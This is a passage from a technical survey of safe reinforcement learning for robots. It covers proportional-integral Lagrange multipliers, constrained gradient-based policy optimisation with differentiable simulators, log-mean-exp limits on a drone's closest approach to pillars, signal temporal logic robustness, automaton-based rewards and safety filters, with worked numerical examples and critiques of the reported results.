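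Stooke and colleagues also add a derivative term, which responds to how fast the cost is changing. In tests on simulated robots trained with PPO, their controller damped the oscillations. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) introduces a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and shows that the earlier multiplier updates are special cases of it. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a neural network to choose a multiplier for each state. Such networks make the oscillation worse, so the method adds an immediate response to violations.

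### A limit on the probability of an accident

*Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Mu and colleagues, 2021) combines a proportional-integral multiplier with backpropagation through a known dynamics model. The method requires a minimum probability, such as 99.9%, that a rollout stays safe at every step, instead of limiting the average total cost.

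The program estimates this probability by counting safe rollouts. The count has no useful gradient, so to compute one the program replaces the count with a product of smooth functions, one per step, each close to 1 in safe states and close to 0 in unsafe ones. Steeper functions bring the gradient closer to the true one. In a test where one car follows another, each function falls from 0.9 to 0.1 as the gap shrinks by about 4 mm. Small batches can easily miss such a narrow range, but Peng and colleagues used 4,096 rollouts per update.

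A strict requirement makes the multiplier overshoot badly. If the requirement is 99.9% and the first policy is safe half the time, the first update adds 0.499 to the running sum. Once every rollout is safe, each update removes only 0.001, so undoing the first update takes 499 more, and the policy is far too cautious in the meantime. To prevent this, Peng and colleagues freeze the sum while the shortfall exceeds 0.2, and let it grow at 30% of the normal rate while the shortfall is between 0.05 and 0.2.

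*Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (Peng, Duan and colleagues, 2021) gives more detail on the car-following task, in which the car had to stay more than 2 m behind a leader whose speed varied randomly. The method met required safe probabilities of 90% and 99.9%, and earned more reward than an ordinary multiplier, which oscillated under the 90% requirement. Neither of the two penalty weights tested met either requirement. With first-order gradients, the policy reached 99.9% in about 250 iterations, at least five times faster than a version that used PPO for the safety gradient. Under the 90% requirement, the final safe probability was 90.0 ± 1.8% over five runs, so some runs presumably ended slightly below 90%.

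A wheeled robot trained with a crude motion model was also tested in five real scenarios. It avoided a moving obstacle in all of them, even when the obstacle was made to block its path. It kept the required distance most of the time, but five runs are far too few to check the 99% requirement used in training.

### Predicting the next policy's cost

A multiplier responds to violations that have already happened, whereas constrained gradient-based policy optimisation (CGPO), the method of Dai and colleagues, predicts the cost of the next policy before choosing the update. They describe CGPO as the first deep-learning algorithm to handle finite-horizon limits effectively. *A Policy Gradient Approach for Finite Horizon Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Guin and Bhatnagar, 2022) had already presented a policy gradient algorithm for such limits, but Dai and colleagues class it as non-deep.

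The prediction is a straight line. If $q = \nabla C(\theta)$ is the cost gradient and δ the change in the parameters, then

$$\hat C(\theta + \delta) = C(\theta) + q^\top \delta, \qquad \big|\hat C(\theta+\delta) - C(\theta+\delta)\big| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2,$$

where ε is the largest curvature of the cost between the old and new parameters. Doubling the step can therefore quadruple the error.

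At θ = 0.5, the cart stops at 0.875 m and the slope of its final position is 1.5. The remaining margin is 0.125 m, so the largest step that the line predicts to be safe is

$$\delta = \frac{0.125}{1.5} \approx 0.083.$$

The prediction for θ = 0.583 is exactly 1 m. The true position is 0.9965 m, so the error is 0.0035 m. This equals the second-order term, $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 \times 0.083^2$, because the curvature of $x(2)$ is −1 everywhere. Here the cart stops short of the limit. If the curvature were +1, it would stop at 1.0035 m and exceed the limit.

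A second step of the same kind brings the cart within 0.01 mm of the limit without crossing it. The plain multiplier took about 15 updates to settle near the limit and crossed it on the way. The cart is an easy case, though, because it has only one parameter and an exact gradient.

### The three cases

CGPO trusts the straight line only within a distance Δ of the current parameters, the radius of the trust region. At every update it solves

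$$\max_{\delta}\; g^\top\delta \quad\text{subject to}\quad e + q^\top\delta \le 0, \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert \le \Delta,$$

where $g$ is the reward gradient and $e = C(\theta) - b$ the amount by which the current cost exceeds the limit (negative if it is within it). The line reaches the limit at a distance of $|e|/\lVert q\rVert$ from the current parameters, which leads to three cases:

1. The current policy is within the limit, and the boundary is further away than Δ. Every permitted step is predicted safe, so CGPO takes a full step along the reward gradient: $\delta = \Delta\, g/\lVert g\rVert$.
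2. The current policy exceeds the limit, and the boundary is further away than Δ. No permitted step is predicted safe, so CGPO ignores the reward and reduces the cost as fast as it can: $\delta = -\Delta\, q/\lVert q\rVert$.
3. The boundary passes through the trust region. CGPO then solves for the best step, which has the form $\delta = (g - \nu q)/\mu$. The multipliers ν and μ belong to the cost limit and the radius.

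In the third case, ν plays the same role as the earlier multiplier λ, but CGPO recalculates ν from the current gradients each time, so there is no running sum to overshoot.

Suppose a policy has two parameters, and only the first affects the safety cost, which rises by 2 per unit. The remaining margin is 0.06, the radius is 0.05, and the reward gradient is (4, 3). A full step along the reward gradient would be (0.04, 0.03), but the predicted cost would rise by 0.08, which is too much. CGPO therefore changes the first parameter by only 0.03, which uses up the margin exactly. It spends the rest of the radius on the second parameter:

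$$\sqrt{0.05^2 - 0.03^2} = 0.04.$$

The predicted gain in reward is 0.24 instead of 0.25, so staying within the limit costs very little here.

In the second case, the cart starts at θ = 0.8 and stops at 1.28 m. The predicted boundary is 0.23 away, so with a radius of 0.1 no permitted step reaches it. CGPO reduces θ to 0.7, and the cart then stops at 1.16 m, which is still unsafe. *CSPO* (2026), a trust-region method that doesn't differentiate the environment model, also corrects violations gradually. Each update is designed to reduce the excess to a chosen fraction of its current value instead of removing it all at once.

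Dai and colleagues calculate $g$ and $q$ by adapting SHAC, with windows of ten steps and two critics, one for the reward and one for the safety cost. Neither critic discounts future rewards or costs, and both take the current time step as an input, because a state with 290 steps left has more cost ahead of it than the same state with ten left.

### How far the cost can exceed the limit

Dai and colleagues prove that if the current policy is within the limit, the next one satisfies

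$$C(\theta_{k+1}) \le b + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon\,\Delta^2.$$

A similar bound limits how much reward a single update can lose. For the cart with a radius of 0.2, the bound is 1.02 m, so the cart might hit a wall 1 cm past the mark.

The bound still allows the cost to exceed its limit, and nobody knows ε for a neural network. If the curvature were 1,000 and the radius 0.1, the cost could exceed its limit by 5. An engineer who knew ε could compensate by lowering the limit by the largest possible excess. Even then, $C$ is an average, so a single rollout can have a far higher cost.

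The proof also assumes exact values of $C$ and $q$. In practice, the program estimates both from a finite batch of rollouts, and the gradient depends on a critic that may be wrong. The cost must have second derivatives for the proof to hold, and these may not exist under hard contact.

### Adapting the radius

Because ε is unknown, CGPO adjusts the radius by comparing its predictions with what happened. It calculates two ratios after each update:

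$$\rho_k = \frac{R(\theta_{k+1}) - R(\theta_k)}{\hat R(\theta_{k+1}) - R(\theta_k)}, \qquad \zeta_k = \frac{|b - C(\theta_{k+1})|}{|C(\theta_{k+1}) - \hat C(\theta_{k+1})|}.$$

The first ratio compares the actual change in reward with the predicted one, and is 0.92 for the cart's first step. The second ratio compares the distance from the limit with the prediction error, so it should be small when the policy is close enough to the limit for an error to matter. If either ratio falls below a lower threshold, CGPO multiplies Δ² by 0.8. If both reach an upper threshold, it multiplies Δ² by 1.25. In Dai and colleagues' tests, adjusting the radius this way gave better rewards and kept the cost closer to its limit than using a fixed radius.

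The formula for ζ has a weakness that the paper doesn't discuss. When the third case uses up the whole margin, the predicted cost equals $b$, so the numerator and denominator are equal and ζ is 1 whether or not the new policy is safe. Both thresholds are below 1, so a violation then doesn't shrink the radius unless the reward prediction was also poor.

### Why advantage-based estimates fail

Most deep-learning methods for constrained problems predict the next policy's cost from advantages. For a safety cost, the advantage $A(s,a)$ of an action is the extra cost that follows it, compared with the policy's average behaviour in the same state. The prediction for a new policy π′ is

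$$\hat C(\pi') = C(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi'(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}\,A(s,a)\right],$$

where the average is over the states and actions of the old policy π. The formula assumes an infinite, discounted sum, and it breaks down at γ = 1 because it divides by zero.

In a 300-step rollout, an action that adds 1 to the cost of every later step adds 300 to the total if taken at the start, but only 10 if taken ten steps before the end. With γ = 0.99, the discounted infinite sum is 100 in both cases, so an estimate based on it understates the added cost of the early action by two-thirds and overstates that of the late action tenfold.

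The formula also evaluates the new policy only in states that the old policy visited. If a slightly different turn at the start of a flight takes the drone past another pillar, the estimate doesn't account for that change in route. This matters less for small updates.

Dai and colleagues tested advantage-based and first-order predictions of the change in cost on an agent that moves along a line for 100 steps and incurs a cost that depends on its position. They divided each prediction's error by the actual change. For the advantage-based prediction, this ratio exceeded 1, so assuming no change would have been more accurate. The first-order prediction was far better, but its errors grew on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, which Dai and colleagues attribute to less reliable derivatives.

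They also compared first-order and zeroth-order gradients for the same prediction. With 100-step rollouts and five update sizes, the average error was between 0.1% and 4% of the true change for first-order gradients, and 36 to 202 times the true change for zeroth-order gradients. They argue that the zeroth-order gradient misses how a policy change alters the states visited later. But that gradient is correct on average, so noise is the more likely cause, especially as their formula subtracts no baseline.

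### Tests on four simulated robots

Dai and colleagues added safety limits to four tasks in Brax, a differentiable physics simulator:

- CartPole balances a pole on a cart, which has to keep away from the centre of its track.
- Reacher moves the tip of a two-jointed arm towards a target, but must not get too close.
- HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, has a limit on its total speed over 200 steps, equivalent to an average of 2.
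- Ant, a four-legged robot, has a similar limit over 300 steps, equivalent to an average of about 3.3.

The speed limits are half the speed of a PPO policy trained without any limit.

The experiments compare CGPO with six other algorithms, using five random seeds. Four of these don't differentiate the simulator. PDO uses an ordinary Lagrange multiplier, and APPO adds a quadratic penalty to damp it. CPO uses advantages to take constrained steps within a trust region. CUP first improves the reward and then moves the policy back within the cost limit. The other two, BPTT-Lag and SHAC-Lag, add an ordinary Lagrange multiplier to BPTT and SHAC. SHAC-Lag also has a critic for the safety cost.

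Each cell gives the number of simulated steps to convergence, in millions, followed by the violation ratio, which is the share of updates near the limit that exceeded it.

| Algorithm | CartPole | Reacher | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDO | 4.99 / 12.01% | 3.99 / 64.42% | 3.43 / 74.58% | 17.0 / 51.84% |
| APPO | 5.95 / 6.59% | 4.22 / 46.04% | 3.58 / 18.33% | 10.8 / 9.54% |
| CPO | 6.72 / 5.96% | 1.98 / 30.68% | 5.81 / – | 16.9 / 24.56% |
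| CUP | 6.84 / 19.21% | 7.76 / 56.12% | 5.12 / 57.40% | 9.29 / 29.79% |
| BPTT-Lag | 3.84 / 23.99% | 2.73 / 67.88% | 2.32 / 61.56% | 21.3 / – |
| SHAC-Lag | 2.32 / 46.31% | 2.96 / 50.59% | 3.15 / 65.90% | 16.7 / 57.53% |
| CGPO | 1.77 / 3.96% | 1.15 / 14.29% | 2.02 / 7.31% | 8.52 / 6.44% |

A dash means the algorithm never found the best policy within the limit and so made no updates near it. This makes the convergence counts in those two cells hard to interpret.

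CGPO converged fastest and had the lowest violation ratio on every task, but it still exceeded the limits. On Reacher, one in seven of its updates near the limit produced a policy that exceeded it. The violation ratio counts policies during training, so it is not the accident rate of the finished policy. It also allows a margin of error around the limit, but Dai and colleagues don't state the margin's size.

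SHAC-Lag and CGPO calculate their gradients similarly, so most of the difference between them should come from how they enforce the limit. On CartPole, SHAC-Lag broke the limit in 46% of the counted updates and CGPO in 4%. APPO, which has no access to the simulator's derivatives, had a lower violation ratio than SHAC-Lag on all four tasks, so first-order gradients alone evidently don't keep a policy within its limit. A proportional-integral multiplier like that of Stooke and colleagues or Peng and colleagues might have reduced the difference, but none of the six methods used one.

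The limits are a poor guide to accidents, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that some may lack physical meaning. A robot can meet a limit on its total speed while running at twice the allowed average for half the time. With a collision cost, the right limit is also hard to choose. On Tan and colleagues' drone, CGPO reached the goal in only 10.3% of flights with a limit of 5, and hit a pillar in 92.75% with a limit of 40.

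### Replacing the simulator with a learned model

For simulators without useful derivatives, Dai and colleagues built a version of CGPO that learns a world model, which is a neural network that predicts the next state, reward and safety cost. In each iteration, the program runs the policy in the simulator and fits the network to the recorded steps by least squares. It then runs the policy in the network and differentiates through those rollouts.

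They tested this on two tasks. In the first, an agent moves along a line and pays a cost of

$$\left(\frac{\lfloor x\rfloor}{10}\right)^2 + 0.1 + 0.1\sin\frac{8x}{\pi}$$

at each step, where $\lfloor x\rfloor$ is its position rounded down to a whole number. The rounding makes the first term flat between whole numbers, so the exact derivative misses the overall trend of the cost. A network fitted to the data can smooth these steps into a usable slope. The second task was Swimmer, a chain of jointed segments that moves through water with a limit on its total speed.

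On both tasks, the policy earned more reward as training went on and stayed within the limit. The network was small, its gradients were imprecise, and training it took extra time. Dai and colleagues give no violation ratios for these runs, so the evidence is weaker than it is for the four robots. The error bound for the linear prediction also doesn't cover the network's errors.

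## Limiting the most dangerous moment instead of the total

A limit on total safety cost can allow a crash and rule out a safe flight. For the drone among pillars, the per-step cost that Tan and colleagues use is about 1 at a pillar's surface, slightly higher inside, and 0.135 half a metre away. They tested CGPO with this cost and a limit of 40 over 300 steps. A drone that stays exactly half a metre from the nearest pillar for all 300 steps (nine seconds) collects about 41 and breaks the limit. A drone that flies straight at a pillar at 1 m/s, spends ten steps about 10 cm inside it and flies straight out collects only about 28. A limit of 5 would rule out this crash, but it would also rule out hovering a metre from a pillar, which collects 5.5.

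### One limit for the worst step

Giving every step its own limit would solve this, but the drone would have 300 constraints. According to *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), the computation grows almost as fast as the cube of the rollout length. Limiting the highest cost in the rollout is easier, because if the worst step is within the limit, every other step is too.

Methods that limit total cost can also limit this maximum if it is rewritten as a sum. The program includes the highest cost so far in the state and counts only the amount by which each step raises it. If the costs are 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.9, the increases are 0.1, 0.3, 0 and 0.5, which add up to the maximum of 0.9. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) limits the maximum in this way, but only on average over rollouts. With a limit of 0.35, half the flights could peak at 0.7 if the other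 half stayed at zero.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) instead adds up the amounts by which individual steps exceed their limit. Steps below the limit count as zero, so a very safe step can't make up for an unsafe one.

An exact maximum is awkward for first-order training because its derivative is zero at every step except the worst. If a flight passes two pillars with peak costs of 0.90 and 0.89, the gradient depends only on the first pillar, so an update can steer the drone away from that pillar and into the second. Tan and colleagues therefore use a smooth approximation of the maximum and a per-step cost designed for it.

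### A clearance cost with a ceiling

Let $s$ be the clearance to the nearest pillar in metres, negative inside the pillar. The cost is

$$c(s) = \big[1 + (c_{\max}-1)\tanh(K\,S(-s))\big]\,e^{-\beta S(s)}, \qquad S(x) = \frac{\ln(1+e^{\kappa x})}{\kappa}.$$

The function $S$ is a smooth version of $\max(0,x)$. With the published settings ($c_{\max}=2$, $K=1$, $\beta=4$, $\kappa=60$), the cost is close to $e^{-4s}$ outside a pillar and close to $1+\tanh(\text{depth})$ inside it.

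| Clearance | Cost | Fall in cost per metre of extra clearance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 m | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| 0.26 m | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| 0 (surface) | 0.97 | 2.4 |
| −0.1 m | 1.10 | 1.0 |
| −0.7 m (close to the pillar's axis) | 1.60 | 0.63 |

This cost slopes on both sides of the surface, so the gradient points out of the pillar. The slope is steepest near the surface, and the ceiling prevents a few deep crashes from dominating the update.

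The ceiling also limits how much the Lagrange multiplier can change in one update. Tan and colleagues change the multiplier by 0.05 times the difference between the measured cost and the limit of 0.35. Since no drone can be deeper than 0.7 m inside a pillar, an update can raise the multiplier by at most about 0.06 and lower it by at most 0.0175.

Tan and colleagues compared this bounded cost with one that has no upper limit, used to train drones in *Back to Newton's Laws* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024). With the published settings, the unbounded cost's barrier term is about 8 at a depth of 10 cm but only 0.0006 at a clearance of 0.26 m. A batch with an aggregate cost of 8 would raise the multiplier by 0.4, and undoing that would take over 14,000 updates of a 20,000-round training run. When Tan and colleagues trained with the unbounded cost, the multiplier kept growing, whereas with the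 bounded cost it levelled off.

### Log-mean-exp

Log-mean-exp (LME) combines the costs $c_1,\dots,c_T$ of a flight into one score:

$$C_{\text{flight}} = \frac{1}{\kappa_T}\ln\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}e^{\kappa_T c_t}\right).$$

The score lies between the average and the maximum step cost. It is close to the average when the temperature $\kappa_T$ is near zero and approaches the maximum as $\kappa_T$ grows. Tan and colleagues use $\kappa_T = 20$. The derivative of the score with respect to the cost of step $t$ is then that step's share of the sum, $e^{20c_t}/\sum_j e^{20c_j}$. If one step has a cost of 0.9 and the other 299 have a cost of 0.1, the high-cost step receives more than 99.9% of the gradient. If the others have a cost of 0.7, it receives only 15%, because there are so many of them.

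Using LME instead of the total reverses both results. The flight that stays half a metre from a pillar scores 0.135, which is within the limit of 0.35. The flight that spends ten steps inside a pillar scores about 0.93, which is above the limit.

The limit of 0.35 corresponds to a clearance of 0.26 m only if the cost is the same at every step. Suppose instead that one step has cost $c$ and the other 299 cost nothing. The flight meets the limit if

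$$\frac{1}{20}\ln\frac{e^{20c}+299}{300} \le 0.35, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c \le 0.635.$$

That is a clearance of 0.11 m, less than half of what the limit appears to require.

Tan and colleagues then apply LME again, across the 256 flights in the batch, with a temperature of 5. This loosens the limit much more. If 255 flights score 0.2 and one crashes with a score of 0.93, the batch score rises only from 0.20 to 0.23. Seven such crashes would raise it to 0.34, which is still within the limit. With a batch temperature of 20, a single crash would raise the score to 0.65, but nearly all of the safety gradient would then come from that one flight. The lower temperature spreads the gradient over more flights, but it also means that a batch with some crashes can stay within the limit.

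### What the convergence theorem promises

Tan and colleagues prove that their updates eventually come close to meeting the limit. Let $\alpha_k$ be the policy's step size at update $k$, $\eta_k$ the multiplier's, $C$ the aggregated cost and $b$ the limit. The theorem assumes that:

- both step sizes shrink to zero, but slowly enough that their sums grow without bound;
- the multiplier changes ever more slowly than the policy, so that $\eta_k/\alpha_k \to 0$, and $\alpha_k\big(1+\sum_{j<k}\eta_j\big) \to 0$;
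- the policy parameters stay within a bounded region;
- whenever $C$ is above the limit or just below it, the size of its gradient is at least some fixed positive number.

The step sizes $\alpha_k = k^{-0.6}$ and $\eta_k = 1/k$ meet the required conditions. The conclusion is that for any tolerance $\varepsilon$, and however long training has run, some later policy satisfies $C \le b + \varepsilon$.

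The proof starts with a large multiplier. The safety gradient then outweighs the task gradient, so every policy update near or above the limit reduces the cost. Because the multiplier moves much more slowly than the policy, it hardly grows before the cost is back within the limit, so it never exceeds some bound Λ. But each update raises the multiplier by at least $\eta_k(C(\theta_k)-b)$. Adding these up gives

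$$\min_{k}\,\big(C(\theta_k)-b\big) \;\le\; \frac{\Lambda}{\sum_k \eta_k},$$

and the right-hand side goes to zero as the sum grows.

This guarantee is weak for an engineer who has to pick a policy to fly. It doesn't ensure that the last policy meets the limit or performs the task well, and it doesn't ensure a small violation within a practical number of updates. With $\eta_k = 1/k$, the step sizes add up to only about 10.5 over 20,000 updates, so a multiplier bounded by 10 guarantees only that the violation is at most 0.95, which allows a crash.

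The assumption about the gradient is the most restrictive. It rules out getting stuck at a local minimum where the cost exceeds the limit, such as a route through the middle of a gap that is too narrow. The written proof covers one pillar with a fixed start and goal, though Tan and colleagues say it extends to the general case. Their experiments also depart from the theorem, as they acknowledge. The listed step sizes are fixed, and the multiplier's is 100 times the policy's.

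### The test on 10,240 flights

Tan and colleagues tested every policy on 64 new pillar layouts. Each layout had 160 pairs of start and goal positions with a pillar between them. Each flight lasted up to 18 seconds.

The fixed-penalty baseline adapts the method of Zhang and colleagues. Its penalty grows as the drone nears an obstacle and is multiplied by the speed of approach, so a drone that is hovering or moving away receives no penalty. The training objective is the task cost plus the time-averaged penalty, multiplied by a hand-chosen weight. Tan and colleagues trained one policy on this objective with first-order gradients and another with PPO. The last three rows of the table use Tan and colleagues' own safety cost with a fixed multiplier.

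| Method | Task cost | Flights that hit a pillar | 5th percentile of closest clearance | Flights that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LME limit with multiplier | 1.17 | 0.44% | 0.018 m | 100% |
| Fixed penalty, first-order | 1.70 | 0% | 0.665 m | 100% |
| Fixed penalty, PPO | 3.48 | 0.18% | 0.504 m | 90.5% |
| CGPO, limit 5 | 6.40 | 4.12% | 0.042 m | 10.3% |
| CGPO, limit 40 | 0.52 | 92.75% | −0.664 m | 97.7% |
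| LME, multiplier fixed at 4 | 0.34 | 99.23% | −0.662 m | 100% |
| LME, multiplier fixed at 16 | 6.76 | 8.66% | −0.044 m | 67.9% |
| LME, multiplier fixed at 32 | 12.05 | 0.29% | 0.081 m | 19.4% |

The fixed penalty with first-order gradients was the safest method in this test. It had no collisions, and 95% of its flights kept at least 0.665 m from every pillar, close to the 0.7 m available in the middle of the narrowest gap. The new method flew much closer to the pillars and had a 31% lower task cost. Tan and colleagues reasonably call this a less conservative trade-off, but they report only one LME limit, so the table doesn't show how the two methods' task costs would compare at the same clearance.

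Tan and colleagues measure clearance from the drone's centre of mass, so at a clearance of 1.8 cm the rotors of any ordinary drone would already have hit the pillar. The usual remedy is to enlarge the pillars in the policy's inputs by the drone's radius plus a margin, which needs no retraining.

The policy exceeded its training limit in this test too. The average flight scored 0.571, and the batch score can't be lower than the average. This is probably because every test flight had a pillar in the way, while many training flights presumably had a clear path. For an 18-second flight, a score of 0.571 means the closest approach was between 3 and 14 cm.

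Tan and colleagues tested CGPO with only two limits, and a limit between them might have worked better. But an engineer can't work out from a total of 5 or 40 what clearance to expect.

They also checked how well different scores separate flights that hit a pillar from those that don't. They used the AUROC, which is the chance that a random collision scores higher than a random safe flight, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was 0.998 for LME and 0.697 for the total. The exact maximum necessarily reached 1.000 because the cost rises as clearance falls. LME also changed little when flight length doubled, while the total varied substantially with length.

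### Denser pillars and real flights

The ranking changed in a room with eight pillars and gaps as narrow as 0.5 m. Over 2,112 flights, the drone reached the goal 99.0% of the time with the new method and 58.3% with the fixed penalty. The fixed-penalty drone failed in narrow passages and when the goal was close to a pillar. Its penalty weight would probably need retuning for such a room.

However, a flight that reaches the goal is not necessarily safe. In the dense room, at least one flight in twenty entered a pillar with each method. The 5th percentile of clearance was 19 cm inside a pillar for the new method and 38 cm inside for the fixed penalty.

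Tan and colleagues then ran the policy, without further training, in Gazebo, a more detailed robot simulator, with real flight-control software. The deepest intrusion into a pillar averaged 19 mm over 100 flights, up from 0.1 mm, and the worst was 97 mm. They suggest enlarging the pillars during training to allow for this difference.

The real drone repeated a tenth of the Gazebo flights without any intrusion. It also flew a circuit of twelve waypoints around four pillars, with corridors as narrow as 1.01 m. It reached every waypoint, but on one leg it intruded into a pillar by up to 8 cm. The policy avoids virtual cylinders, and the physical obstacles in the room only stood in for them, so an intrusion doesn't necessarily mean a crash.

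The fixed-penalty approach has the more impressive flight record. Zhang and colleagues used it to train policies that avoid obstacles with only a depth camera, then flew them through real forests at up to 20 m/s. Their simulator treats the drone as a point mass, and they shrink the gradient at every backward step so that it reflects mainly the obstacles the drone can currently see. Nobody has yet shown that a limit on the worst moment works under those conditions.

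### Requirements about order and time

"Reach A and never enter B" concerns the best moment of a rollout as well as the worst. Signal temporal logic, a formal language for such requirements, converts them into a number called robustness, which is positive if the rollout satisfies the requirement and negative if it doesn't. Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues (2025), in *STLCG++*, set out the rules. "Always" becomes a minimum over time, "eventually" a maximum over time, and "and" the smaller of two values. If $a_t$ is the depth inside A and $b_t$ the distance from B, both negative on the wrong side, then

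$$\rho = \min\Big\{\max_t a_t,\; \min_t b_t\Big\}.$$

Suppose $a$ is −1, −0.3 and 0.1 over three steps, and $b$ is 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4. The robot ends 0.1 m inside A and never comes closer than 0.2 m to B, so ρ is 0.1. Deadlines restrict the range of $t$. *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026) gives the example of reaching a goal within five seconds while staying in a safe region.

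With a differentiable model, the program can backpropagate from robustness to the policy. *Signal Temporal Logic Neural Predictive Control* (2023) trained a neural controller this way, using smooth versions of the minimum and maximum. Because the optimisation happens during training, the trained controller can run in real time.

The choice of formula for "always" matters a great deal. Kogkalidis (2026), in *Backward through Time, Algebraically*, describes three ways in which the gradient can become nearly useless. Imagine that a condition has a truth value of 0.98 at each of 300 steps:

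- The minimum is 0.98, but its gradient reaches only one step.
- Adding up the shortfalls gives 1 − 300 × 0.02 = −5, which the formula cuts off at 0, so the gradient is zero.
- Multiplying the values gives 0.002, and the gradient is about as small.

For logics with truth values between 0 and 1, Kogkalidis argues that every continuous version of "and" combines these three behaviours.

### Smoothing that does not hide a violation

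*SparseMax-∂STL* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a path can break a rule and still pass when the check uses a smooth approximation. The usual approximation to the maximum of $m$ values is log-sum-exp, $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_i e^{\beta z_i}$, which can exceed the true maximum by up to $\ln m/\beta$. In the paper's example, a wheeled robot must stay out of a red disc until it has reached a green one. A path that cut 1.5 cm into the red disc still had a smoothed robustness of +0.024. When a solver minimised effort subject only to the smoothed robustness being non-negative, it returned a path that went 5.8 cm into the red disc.

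Subtracting $\ln m/\beta$ fixes this and gives exactly log-mean-exp, which never exceeds the true maximum. That makes it cautious for robustness, where higher values are better, but optimistic for a safety cost, where higher values are worse. This is why a step with a cost of 0.635 can pass under the drone's limit of 0.35.

The corrected formula kept the robot 4.5 cm outside the red disc, but its gradient fades on long paths. In the example, the robot cut into the disc and then waited just outside it. When the wait grew from 3 to 130 seconds, the weight on the steps inside the disc fell from 0.68 to 0.19. Damera and colleagues replace the formula with one based on sparsemax, which gives a weight of exactly zero to every step beyond a threshold. With this formula, the weight on the steps inside the disc stayed at 1, and the robot kept 8.7 cm away.

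Sparsemax ignores any step beyond the threshold, so the solver receives no signal when that step is about to become the critical one. Its estimates are also more pessimistic, and in tight spaces the solver may reject every workable path.

### Learning from an automaton

Robustness depends on the whole rollout, but SHAC's critic uses only the current state. A drone's position, for example, doesn't show whether it visited A ten seconds ago. Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025), in *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation*, add the missing memory to the state. They use linear temporal logic, which can express order and repetition but not deadlines in seconds. A program translates each formula into an automaton, a small machine that records how far the task has progressed.

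For "reach A and never enter B", the automaton needs three states: waiting, reached and failed. An ordinary automaton jumps between these states, so its reward has no useful derivative. Bozkurt and colleagues replace each yes-or-no condition with a probability, calculated by applying a sigmoid (a smooth step function) to the condition's margin. The automaton then holds a probability for each state.

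Suppose the automaton starts in "waiting", and at the first step the robot is in A with probability 0.3 and in B with probability 0.1. The automaton moves to "failed" with probability 0.1 and to "reached" with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and stays in "waiting" with probability 0.63. If the probability of being in A rises to 0.8 at the next step, the probability of "reached" rises to 0.70 and that of "failed" to 0.19. The reward depends on the probability of "reached", so its gradient can flow back to the robot's actions.

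Bozkurt and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of such rewards with a car that starts at 10 m/s and brakes at a constant rate. It has to stop in a parking area without driving over the grass between 20 and 30 m ahead. Any rate between 2.5 and 5 m/s² works. At 1.5 m/s², the car also stops in a parking area, 33 m ahead, but only after crossing the grass. The reward is almost flat except near the edges of the successful range, so noisy gradient estimates can easily point the wrong way.

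The experiments used a pole on a cart and three simulated legged robots. Each legged robot had to keep its body above a critical height, return repeatedly to a greater height, speed up and then stop. The score runs from 0 to 1 and approximates the probability of satisfying the formula. SHAC and its successor AHAC exceeded 0.8 on the cart and the one-legged robot within 20 million simulated steps. PPO needed 100 million steps on the one-legged robot, and soft actor-critic learned nothing useful on the cart. On the two-legged robot, SHAC and AHAC exceeded 0.9, while PPO converged to a worse policy.

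The smooth reward seems to be the main reason. When Bozkurt and colleagues gave SHAC and AHAC the ordinary, discrete reward, both mostly did worse than PPO and soft actor-critic. With much simpler formulas, all four algorithms succeeded.

Smoothing also requires the policy to keep a safety margin that the formula doesn't specify. Bozkurt and colleagues describe a sigmoid that takes lengths in centimetres. On that scale, a robot that stays 5 cm above its critical height has a 0.7% probability of failure at each step, which adds up to 87% over 300 steps, even though the robot never breaks the rule. At 10 cm, the total is about 1%.

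The paper's bound on the difference between the smooth and discrete scores looks too small for formulas with several conditions. The proof covers only the case in which the automaton misreads every condition at once, but misreading the safety condition alone is enough to send it to "failed".

A single score also mixes safety with everything else, so a result of 0.9 doesn't show whether the remaining 0.1 comes from falls or from failing to stop. Bozkurt and colleagues accept that constrained optimisation may handle safety better, and suggest combining the two. A separate limit could then keep the drone away from the pillars while the automaton tracks which waypoints the drone has visited.

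## Putting a safety filter between the policy and the model

A safety filter sits between the policy and the environment model and can stop individual unsafe actions, whereas a limit on safety cost only influences which policy training produces. The filter replaces each action $a$ that the policy proposes with an action $a_s$ from the safe action set, which contains only actions that keep the system in safe states. If that set is correct, even an untrained policy stays safe.

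An engineer could train without the filter and add it afterwards, but this can waste performance. Suppose an action is safe when $a_1 \le 1$, and the reward is

$$r = -(a_1-2)^2-(a_1-a_2)^2.$$

Unfiltered training finds the action with the highest reward, (2, 2). A filter that picks the nearest safe action changes it to (1, 2), which earns −2, although the safe action (1, 1) would earn −1. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, describe the same problem for Q-learning, which estimates the value of every action and picks the best one. Their remedy for Q-learning is to search for the best action only within the safe set.

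A policy network can instead learn with the filter in place. In first-order training, the gradient then has to pass through the filter as well as the model:

$$\frac{dr_t}{da} = \left(\frac{\partial r}{\partial a_s} + \frac{\partial r}{\partial s_{t+1}}\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_s}\right)\frac{\partial a_s}{\partial a}.$$

The last factor is the filter's Jacobian, and it determines how much the policy can learn from a corrected action.

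### Boundary projection

The most common filter, boundary projection, chooses the safe action closest to the proposal:

$$a_s = \arg\min_{u \,\in\, A_{\text{safe}}(s)} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u - a\rVert^2.$$

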